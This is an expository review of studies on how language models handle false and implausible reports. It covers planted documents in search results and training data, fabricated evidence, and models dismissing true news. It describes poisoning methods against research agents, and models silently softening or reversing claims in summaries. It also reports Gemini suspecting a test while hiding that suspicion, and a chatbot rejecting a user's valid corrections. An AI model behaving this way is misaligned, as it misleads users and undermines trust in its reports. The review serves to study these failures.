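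In one Llama model, researchers could tell from the internal activity whether the model judged an answer valid, but changing that signal barely affected its final answer. The information was also available in a Gemma model, and a similar change did affect its answers, so only Gemma's answers clearly depended on it.

Conversely, *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that information about a model's errors may influence its answers without being available when the model assesses itself. It cites research in which the probability a model assigned to its own answer predicted how it would respond to contrary advice. Models changed their answers easily when this probability was below a sharp threshold and became resistant when it was above.

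However, a confident model may still follow a false document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when models had a single text and no prompt to recall their own knowledge, four out of five followed the text 97 to 100% of the time when they had been least certain and 94 to 99% of the time when they had been most certain.

Models should sometimes follow an implausible text, such as when their task is to report data faithfully whether or not it is true. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which models wrote prose from tables of facts, some of them false. The judge that agreed best with human raters scored the prose based on false facts only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale.

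### Implausible claims in training documents

Unlike reading a document, training on it changes a model's parameters and can change what the model believes in later conversations. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how much the plausibility of a false claim affects this process. For each of 24 false claims, they trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

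Some claims were about recent events, such as a golfer turning down a contract. Others were technical falsehoods that look reasonable at first, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most blatant claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law), contradicted basic knowledge.

After training, the models usually treated the more plausible claims as ordinary knowledge, using them in practical tasks and defending them when another model pointed out contradictions. Their belief in blatant falsehoods broke down more easily. For example, a model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it.

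This shows that prior plausibility matters, but not that the models checked whether each claim was possible. Basic facts about gravity appear in a great many texts, so the models had also seen the most evidence against the blatant falsehoods. The technical falsehoods are more revealing because their conflict with how the world works was apparent only on closer inspection. Training usually made the models believe them.

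Warnings in training documents do little to stop models from adopting false claims. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) describes experiments by Mayne and colleagues, who trained three models on documents containing six outrageous claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. A Qwen model expressed belief in the claims 2.5% of the time on average before training and 92.4% afterwards. When the documents explicitly said the claims were false, the average was still 88.6%.

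Repeating the warnings or attributing the documents to an unreliable source did not prevent this. Documents that gave the correct fact, such as the name of the real winner, worked better but still left belief at 39.9%. Models trained with the warnings also used the false claims in their reasoning. When someone who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds asked about racing Sheeran, the models predicted that Sheeran would win easily.

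Sheeran's victory is absurd but breaks no law of nature, which may be why it was easier to implant than a false law of gravity. The two teams also measured belief differently, so their results are hard to compare directly. If the effect of warnings extends to ordinary training, texts that repeat Herodotus's figures to reject them could make a model more likely to believe the figures.

### Implausible claims in the prompt

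A false claim in a prompt usually has a shallower effect. Slocum and colleagues also wrote system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to persuade a model of the same claims when it had not been trained on them. Even with the most convincing prompts, the model used most of the claims in its tasks but often abandoned them when someone challenged it or told it to reason from first principles.

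In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements between special tags in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model. When the model went along with a statement, it almost always mentioned that the information came from the prompt. On simple questions, it presented the false statement as its own knowledge only 9% of the time.

The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words most closely associated with it. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared much more often when the original model processed a false statement than when it did not. The model's internal activity therefore reflected the falsehood, even when the model might later use the statement in an answer.

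Special training could remove this separation. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about many different false statements, with each document preceded by its statement in tags, and then tested it on statements it had never seen. The model presented these new statements as its own knowledge 65% of the time after training on 100 statements, and 86% of the time after training on 10,000. The internal signs of falsehood also fell to about the level for true statements. However, the model gave up its new beliefs under pressure more readily than models trained on one particular falsehood.

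This training was meant to help researchers test how models behave when they believe something false. It does not show that models normally believe whatever they read. The untrained model's habit of naming the prompt as its source is closer to what a research assistant should do, because "Herodotus says five million" can be true even if "five million men invaded Greece" is false. But the assistant must still decide whether to rely on the figure.

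## Credulity in models that search for evidence

A research report can look thorough even when the assistant has taken a clear answer from one page, treated it as settled and built the rest of the report on it. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) gives a small example about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles on different websites put the fine at $2.5 million. One article on an unreliable site put it at $8.7 million, citing a study that appeared nowhere else. GPT-4o searched once, read that article and answered $8.7 million with a stated confidence of 90%.

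The false article also claimed that other sources disagreed with it because they took the $2.5 million figure from an early draft of the law. Counting sources could not rule this out, because four articles might all have repeated an outdated draft. But one of the four quoted the Treasury's guidance on enforcing the law, and another took the figure from a court case. A figure dropped before the law passed would be unlikely to appear in either, so reading two more pages would have shown that the explanation was false.

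### One false article at the top of the results

Shah and Ozgur used GPT-5 to generate four small artificial webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, so they knew the truth about everything in them. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, which left 587. Six models answered each question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first results page. The true articles remained available, and the models could use their search and reading tools for up to 100 rounds.

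| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

The models did not search much more when sources conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so users could not have relied on it to tell which answers to doubt. The prompt had warned the models that some articles might contain fabrications and told them to compare several sources.

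Reading more did not always help. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles about the fine, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, which shows that the questions were answerable. The comparison is rough because it covered only 50 questions, and people answered each one in both conditions and may have remembered some answers. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier.

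### False conclusions in long reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open-source assistants that write long reports, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion, generated documents supporting it and added these to the search results. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

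One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is unknown. The false documents described a fictitious new feature in a chemistry program that supposedly solved the problem automatically and was already used by 92% of research groups.

No report reached the false conclusions without the false documents, but 54.7% did when there was one false document. Adding up to four more raised this only to 58–61%. The table shows what else made a difference, with results averaged over the six combinations of assistant and model.

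| What the researchers varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Prestige of the source | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Format | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
| When the documents appeared | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Position in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |

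The assistants adopted nearly half of the false conclusions even when the sources had little prestige, although they were able to check the claims. Trusting a prestigious institute more than a hobbyists' forum is reasonable, and a reader with no way to check might well believe a paper from a leading university. The effect of format is harder to defend, since anyone can write a blog post in the style of a paper.

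The stage at which the false documents arrived had the largest effect. When they arrived in the first search, WebThinker adopted 28% of the false conclusions and DeerFlow adopted 53%. When they arrived just before writing, WebThinker adopted 88% and DeerFlow 83%. WebThinker's early resistance therefore probably came from later research crowding out the false claims, since it rarely rejected them when no research remained. It also sometimes failed to retrieve the false documents. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker retrieved one in 72% of tasks and DeerFlow in 94%, but once they had retrieved one, they adopted its conclusion at similar rates (76% and 81%).

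The commercial assistant Gemini Deep Research adopted 27% of the false conclusions with one document and 54% with three. It was much more sensitive to prestige, and adopted only 8% when the sources had little prestige. Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents as local files, which the assistant may have weighted differently from web pages.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access had all judged to be false. They conclude that models can recognize a falsehood in isolation and still adopt it during research. That may be right, but the models' perfect agreement results from this selection, and it does not show how often the same models would reject true documents.

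Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. In DeerFlow, an instruction to verify important claims lowered adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to 20–58%. Combining the two measures worked best for two models but left Intern-S1-Pro at 62%, worse than either measure alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

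### Why the studies disagree about search rank

Zhu and colleagues moved documents up and down the list of search results and found that position hardly mattered. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too heavily on the top result, but they present this as a hypothesis. The two sets of results do not conflict, because Shah and Ozgur compared a false article in first place with no false article at all. They acknowledge that this comparison cannot separate the effect of the article's position from the effect of its content.

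Rank could still matter more in one setting than in the other. In the artificial webs, a model had to choose which of ten results to open, and one that stopped after the first never read the rest. Zhu and colleagues wrote search previews that implied the false conclusion, so an assistant could pick it up without opening the page. They also used up to three false documents, and their assistants gathered material for a long report instead of a short answer.

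The experiments also differed in how easily a model could find contrary evidence. In the artificial webs, a model that looked further down the list would find a rival answer, but few web pages deny that a nonexistent software feature exists. Moving the false article to tenth place in Shah and Ozgur's experiment would be a simple test of how much its position mattered.

### Stopping early and weighing badly

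An assistant can reach a false conclusion because it never looked for a second source or because it found one and judged badly. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes an experiment with newer models that helps to distinguish these two causes. The researchers wrote 100 questions that a model could answer only by combining several records. One was which supplier had a valid safety certificate and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records led to the right supplier. The researchers then added one false document to the searchable collection, such as a short trade-magazine review naming the wrong supplier.

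| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it found a complete set of records in 16 of the 100 tasks instead of 45. But when the researchers gave it all the records along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly, so it could usually weigh the evidence well but often stopped searching before it had collected enough.

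A simple model from the same paper shows how much damage early stopping can do. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to refute a false answer, and before each one there is a probability s that it stops and accepts that answer. The probability that it ends up with the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 20% and m is 5, this is 67%, even if the agent always judges correctly once it has all the evidence. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent isn't using the budget it has.

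Early stopping does not explain every failure. The researchers examined three of GPT-5.4's wrong answers in detail. In one case, it stopped after two searches, before finding anything that could settle the question. In another, it made nine searches and found records showing that one supplier met both conditions and that the other had delivered a shipment 36 minutes late. It retrieved the record of the late delivery twice and still chose the late supplier.

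Three hand-picked cases cannot show how common each failure is, and the larger counts are ambiguous. GPT-5.4 switched from the right answer to the planted one in 68 tasks, and it had found a complete set of records in only 10 of them. Some of the other 58 may still have been failures of judgement, because a single late delivery is enough to rule a supplier out.

Instructions helped most when they named the problem. Telling GPT-5.4 to verify its answer raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. Warning it that summaries might conflict with the underlying records, and telling it to trust the records if they did, raised the number to 67. But this warning describes the trap in the test, and a user with an ordinary question would not know which trap to warn about.

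The apparent source of the false document had a limited effect on whether GPT-5.4 accepted it. On questions it had answered correctly without the document, the model adopted the planted answer 84% of the time when the document was presented as a trade magazine article, 83% when it was presented as an official audit report, and 54% when it was presented as an anonymous, hedged forum post.

### Evidence made to be believed

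When researchers give a model the evidence directly, any mistake comes from its judgement, not from ending a search too early. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models this way. GPT-4.1 turned real news articles into 4,800 false claims, invented supporting evidence for each, and then revised that evidence to remove conflicts with well-known facts. The tested models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

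GPT-5 gave the subtlest false claims an average rating of 1.94 without any evidence. The first drafts of the evidence lowered this to 1.72, but it rose to 3.57 after one round of rewriting and 3.91 after three. Across the models, ratings rose by an average of 93%, though that percentage overstates the effect because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's increase covered about half of the scale's range.

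The first drafts failed, apparently because GPT-5 detected that something was wrong with them. The rewriting removed the contradictions that a model could detect from its own knowledge. A model's ability to detect implausible claims therefore offers some protection against careless fabrications, but little against someone who has first checked the story for obvious problems.

Some of the increase in belief may have been reasonable, since human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, and credible evidence should raise belief. Every claim was false, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have believed true claims more. It is more worrying that a single invented item was enough to raise GPT-5's ratings by 85%. The evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's answers to practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

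Wan and colleagues tested one model, Qwen-turbo, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and it was more credulous with reasoning. It rated the subtlest claims 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. They suggest that reasoning models look for coherence within the material they receive, and well-made fabrications are coherent.

A warning from another model about the apparent purpose of the evidence lowered GPT-5's average rating of the subtlest claims from 3.91 to 2.81. But genuine evidence is also often written to persuade, so such a warning could make a model doubt true claims.

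Finding such evidence through a search may add to its influence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributed the same false answers to different sources and found that models were particularly influenced by answers attributed to the official output of a lookup tool. This agrees with Kawada and Kellis's finding that models gave their own prior beliefs less weight when an answer came as tool output.

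### Taking politicians at their word

Some statements are implausible because of how people behave. FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes three forecasts in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a negotiating position as a reliable guide to what would happen.

In October 2025, President Trump cut off diplomatic contact with Venezuela. Using only material from that month, Opus gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year. It reasoned that this would require a dramatic reversal by Trump, and it mentioned his history of sudden reversals but gave it little weight. Trump phoned President Maduro in November, and both men later confirmed the call.

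The second forecast was about a Nigerian lecturers' union on a two-week warning strike. Its president said the next strike would be total, with "no going back", and Opus gave a 72% chance of a full national strike. At the same press conference, the president had said the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin the next one. Opus found this remark but gave it little weight. The union suspended its strike a week later and signed an agreement with the government in December.

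In the third case, the speaker of Lebanon's parliament declared that an American-led initiative for talks with Israel had collapsed. Although Opus cited an article describing American pressure for direct negotiations, it gave them a 3% chance of being announced by the end of the year, but they began in December.

Bayes' rule shows why a threat like the union's deserves little weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unions threaten total action 95% of the time when they are going to strike and 80% of the time when they are going to settle. The threat then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, because a union that hopes to settle has almost as much reason to make it. Opus would have needed a much larger ratio to justify relying on the threat as heavily as it did.

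FutureSearch chose these cases because the forecasts failed, and events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so Opus's reasoning is better evidence of credulity than the outcomes are. Expert reviewers of a larger set of Opus's forecasts also identified failure to recognize negotiating tactics as one of its main weaknesses in strategic reasoning. FutureSearch believes most people would have seen through Trump's announcement, but it gives no human forecasts for these three questions.

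These were failures of weighing. In all three cases, Opus had already found the information that should have made it doubt the public statement.

### Cases in public products

Two hoaxes show that widely used chatbots can be credulous outside experiments. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain explains how he published a blog post ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Futurism, Claude was not fooled. Other chatbots sometimes noted the post might be a joke, until Germain added a line saying it was not satire.

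A hot-dog contest is fairly plausible, but the only testimony for this one came from its supposed winner. No independent source existed, so further searching could only have shown that nobody else had reported it. A careful assistant would have said that the claim rested on one man's blog.

A Business Insider reporter tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but failed. Germain thinks his own claim had the advantage because other pages had repeated it, including his BBC article explaining that it was false. Gizmodo later reported that Google and ChatGPT had stopped repeating Germain's claim.

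In the second hoax, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a medical condition that supposedly discoloured the eyelids of people who spent too long looking at screens. She mentioned it in blog posts and in preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed. The OECD incident record *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that presented the disease as real.

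In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots first suggested more common explanations, such as allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after ruling these out. They therefore gave some weight to how rare the condition seemed, but not to the possibility that it did not exist.

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the chatbots more confident, because the disease now appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. But the journal article relied on her preprints, so it was not independent evidence. Readers could have discovered the hoax from the preprints alone, which stated that the entire paper was made up and thanked colleagues aboard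 the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory.

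## Dismissiveness towards true reports

Models also make the opposite mistake and reject reports that are true. Some deny that the event happened, invent an innocent explanation for the reports, or call the evidence a forgery. Others weaken a source's claim when they summarize it, without telling the reader.

### The capture of Maduro

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, WIRED asked the free versions of several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. According to WIRED's article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested that the user had probably confused the story with real events that people describe misleadingly online.

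Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied the capture. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the chatbot's statement that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", which was true of late 2025 but irrelevant to that morning. Claude corrected itself after checking for recent developments. It listed ten news sources, including NBC News and Breitbart, and summarized the morning's events. Google's chatbot also got the news right, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

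Peirce wanted anyone who rejects a report to explain how people came to make it, and then to test that explanation. ChatGPT offered an explanation but probably didn't search for evidence, since Claude's search shows that the reports were easy to find. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* quotes a Perplexity spokesperson as saying that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud". The Review interprets this to mean that the system then used less computing power on the question and may have answered from old data. If so, flagging the question led to less checking, when it should have led to more.

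*AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026), a blog post summarizing WIRED's article about the test, repeats the denial by calling the capture a "fictional event" used to test the chatbots. An assistant that searches for the capture could find this post and mistake it for evidence that nothing happened.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release, and it rejected his statement that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reproduces his account. When Karpathy showed Gemini recent articles and images, it accused him of making them with generative AI. It pointed out supposed "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries and argued that the thumbnails in real Google results were artificial. Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it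 on, Gemini searched the web and accepted that he was right.

ChatGPT apparently denied the capture without looking for evidence, whereas Gemini had evidence and rejected it. A rule about when to search might have fixed ChatGPT's mistake, but Gemini needed to judge the evidence better. Gemini had some reason to trust its own search more than a stranger's documents, since a user can forge an article. But if it could find "dead giveaways" in genuine pages, it would probably have found them in any page, so they were not evidence of forgery.

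Searching did not always remove the doubt. *Gemini's hypothetical present* describes asking Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 who led the Department of War. The model found news stories from 2026 and reasoned that they suggested "alternate reality or satire", yet it correctly answered Pete Hegseth. For another question, it decided that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it. *Gemini's hypothetical present* reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end.

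*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (Blair, 2025) describes the same behaviour in an editing task. Gemini called a factual newsletter "purely fictional" in its reasoning, but returned the edits without mentioning this. Pradhan and Goley had found models that justifiably doubted impossible statistics but did not change their estimates. Gemini's doubt was unjustified, so ignoring it did no harm.

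### What the models should have expected

Developers take months to prepare a model for release, and people then use it for months or years, so a model should expect the present to be well after the end of its training data. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Gemini 3's data ran only to 2024. Gemini 3 should therefore have considered 2025 a likely year before seeing any evidence, and Karpathy's word alone that it was 2025 should have been nearly enough to convince it.

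The capture of Maduro had a much lower prior probability, but the lack of any report in a model's training data was no reason to lower it further. The formula for a missing mechanism applies here too, with k as the probability that the training data would mention the event if it had happened. For an event after the training data ends, k is 0, so multiplying the odds by 1 − k doesn't change them.

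Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of such a capture since the end of training was 1 in 1,000. A question that assumes the capture happened is weak testimony that it did. If people are 100 times as likely to ask it when the capture is real, the probability rises to about 9%. At that point, ChatGPT could reasonably have doubted the story but not ruled it out.

Many of the ten sources Claude found probably relied on the same official announcement, so they were not all independent. Even if together they multiplied the odds by only 1,000, they would raise the probability from 9% to 99%.

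Gemini had some reason to suspect that it was being tested, because developers do test models with invented scenarios. But such a test would seldom include a year of consistent news from many outlets. Gemini also treated the date in its instructions as a sign of a test, although developers commonly give models the date in ordinary use, so it was hardly evidence either way.

### Later cases in 2026

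Similar mistakes continued during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, repeatedly said over several hours that a real photograph of war damage was an old one. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* quotes a Spanish fact-checker who found that Grok called the media reports a hoax while accepting unsupported messages from disinformation accounts. The German broadcaster DW reports that Grok also wrongly linked real footage of an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, to a 2014 attack in Pakistan.

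Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was about to check, and repeated the questions after publishing its articles. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. In most of them the model accepted something false, such as a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window, and in only four did it deny something real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made two of these four errors, calling genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated both before and after Full Fact published its article. Grok made the other two, denying that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales and that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York.

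Four errors out of 39 do not show that dismissiveness is rare. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that turn out to be false, so the models had few chances to reject a true one. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

A model can also dismiss a correction that it could easily check. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a September 2026 case in which ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" contains three e's. It spelled the word correctly, with four e's, but still rejected the user's repeated corrections. An OpenAI employee explained that voice mode was running an older model, which could have passed the question to a stronger one but did not.

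### Softening what a document says

An assistant can dismiss a report without the reader noticing, by changing what the report says. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) with 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the models agreed with and the other a conflicting claim. Each presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers counted a model's summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate note of disagreement.

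The researchers tested 22 models, including versions from different stages of training, and all were less faithful to claims they disagreed with. When simply asked for a summary, the models faithfully summarized these claims 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points less often than claims they agreed with. The gap was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully summarized about 99% of the claims it agreed with but only 66.7% of those it disagreed with. Larger models tended to do worse. For example, the gap was 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points in the 70-billion-parameter version.

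Some summaries softened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "alleges". Others reversed it without warning. Preference training teaches a model to favour one of two answers. In the largest Tulu 3 model, it reduced faithful summaries on safety-related and socially sensitive topics from 90.9% to 36.3% and raised silent reversals from 6.2% to 46.9%.

The conflicting claims in these documents were false or harmful, so the models were often right to disbelieve them, though they should still have reported them accurately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to dismissing true reports when it had to reason step by step before summarizing. It was faithful to only 42.4% of the claims it should have agreed with, and it often described the documents as parodies or thought experiments. Zahraei and colleagues found that it was also suspicious of correct but counterintuitive claims.

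Softening can also make readers count a claim's implausibility twice. Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 99, and a report of it has a likelihood ratio of 99. A reader who saw the original report would consider the claim as likely as not. But if an assistant writes that the source "alleges" the claim because it finds the claim implausible, the reader may treat the report as having a likelihood ratio of only 10. The reader then applies the same prior odds and gives the claim a probability of about 9%.

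A better approach is to report the claim accurately and add any doubts separately, as Herodotus did with the Phoenician sailors' report that the sun was on their right. If he had softened or omitted it, later readers would have lost the best evidence for the voyage.

Instructing models to report claims faithfully does not reliably make them do so. In tests by Zahraei and colleagues, such instructions helped most models but made five of the fifteen worse. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim accurately and added a disclaimer. After it was instructed not to add opinions, its faithfulness on sensitive topics fell by 26.3 points. Changing the training worked better. When the researchers rebuilt the preference data to favour faithful summaries of conflicting claims, the gap in one model fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

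Models softened the claims in real posts more often than they reversed them. The researchers gave seven models 328 posts containing health misinformation. When they asked for no reasoning, 37 to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, and most of these weakened the claim. Only 2 of all 4,592 responses, with and without reasoning, silently reversed the claim.

### Rejecting plainly true statements

Models sometimes reject entirely plausible statements. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray, Qi and colleagues (*Chunky Post-Training*, 2026) found this and similar failures with a program that searches for prompts that cause a particular kind of mistake. The program generates many prompts, identifies the features of those that work best and combines these features in new prompts.

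When the program looked for unjustified contradictions, 52% of the prompts it finally selected for Haiku 4.5 produced one. The figure was 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the program kept the prompts that worked best. Rephrasing the prompts reduced the failures only slightly, though, so they depended little on exact wording. Some resembled Gemini's accusations against Karpathy. When a user asked about an article of China's law on veterans, one model called it "a fabricated jailbreak attempt", meaning a trick to get round its safety rules.

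Murray and colleagues traced one such habit in an earlier 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model to its training data, which is public. In about 250 training examples, the question asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answer rejected the premise. The model learned to reject true premises in questions of the same form. When asked when Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had.

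The researchers then trained models on different mixtures of these examples. Removing some of the false premises, or adding true ones with correct answers, made the models reject fewer true facts, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The original mixture had taught the models to associate a form of question with a denial.

### The case for a sceptical default

A model has good reason to be sceptical at first of striking reports online, because many are false and people plant some of them deliberately, as the experiments with false documents in search results showed. Scepticism can also work well in practice. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated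 them uncritically less often than search engines did.

Even the capture of Maduro came with plenty of false evidence. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* shows that several widely shared photographs were forgeries, some with a watermark from Google's AI tools. MCAC's *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* describes fake and misleading images and videos that reached millions, some with help from Trump and Elon Musk.

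But a fake photograph is poor evidence that an event did not happen, because people fake pictures of real events as well as invented ones. In the Minab school case, Full Fact found that a widely shared burial image was AI-generated, but satellite images showed strikes around the school. A careful assistant would discard the image and use the remaining evidence to judge whether the attack happened. An assistant can also reasonably start from doubt if it then checks, as Claude did.

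### A briefing on misinformation

General warnings can make people doubt true and false reports alike. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to avoid this by teaching the techniques that make false claims persuasive. They analysed 214,646 professionally fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted the techniques into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Fear, conspiracy and fabrication often appeared together.

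They first tested a briefing based on this analysis on GPT-4o-mini, using 40 true claims and 240 false ones about events after its training. GPT-4o had written the false claims. The model rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 while playing one of 50 American adults. The researchers measured discernment as the average rating of true claims minus that of false claims.

| Briefing given to GPT-4o-mini | Gap between true and false claims |
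|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Reminder to consider accuracy | 0.77 |
| Reminder that persuasion does not prove a claim false | 1.00 |
| Misinformation techniques | 1.61 |
| Techniques and the reminder about persuasion | 2.06 |

The full briefing, in the last row, raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered that of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63. The reminder about persuasion seems to have affected the gap between the ratings more than the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Guo and colleagues found that a true claim ranked above a false one about 81 to 82% of the time with the techniques, with or without the reminder, compared with 68% without a briefing.

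The reminder mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims where the model reported no factual knowledge, learning the techniques without the reminder cut the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 to 0.44. It rated true claims lower but false ones no lower, which is a worse result than the checklists that made some models trust valid statistics less. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96.

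The effect on people was much smaller. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 American adults to the same five briefings and asked each to rate 20 of the claims. The full briefing widened the average gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. On claims that people found unfamiliar, it widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). On familiar claims, the difference was only 0.04. The average rating of true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, so the briefing did not make people more cynical about them.

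In the groups that learned the techniques, 85% of people finished, compared with 92% in the others, so those who remained may have been more motivated. An AI model wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so differences in style may have helped participants tell them apart. The researchers also did not choose the true claims for being hard to believe. The briefing teaches readers to notice how a claim tries to persuade them, which would be little help with a plainly worded report of something that seems impossible.

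## How the trade-off could be tested

Most experiments on credulity use only false reports, and most known cases of dismissiveness involve true ones, so neither can measure discernment. A test of discernment would need both kinds of report, and a way to work out how much each report should change a careful reader's beliefs. History exams are an obvious place to look for such a test, because weighing old reports is part of a historian's job.

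### What history benchmarks measure

*Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the 2023, 2024 and 2025 history exams of the *Matura*, Poland's school-leaving examination. The exams combine short questions about texts, maps and photographs with a long essay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the average examinee scored 44.1%.

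The models' mistakes are more informative than their total scores. Trzoss and colleagues found that models often took information from a source without considering who wrote it and when. One question asked which of three documents was the oldest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, got this wrong in all three attempts, and so did three others. Six models also failed every time on a question that asked which of two passages from a chronicle described later events. This is weaker evidence, because comparing the events was a sensible way to start.

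On some essay topics, examinees should have argued against the thesis in the question, but GPT-5.4 supported it in two-thirds of the essays on those topics. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15 and those that took the right side averaged 14.69, so marks like these cannot show whether a model reaches sound conclusions.

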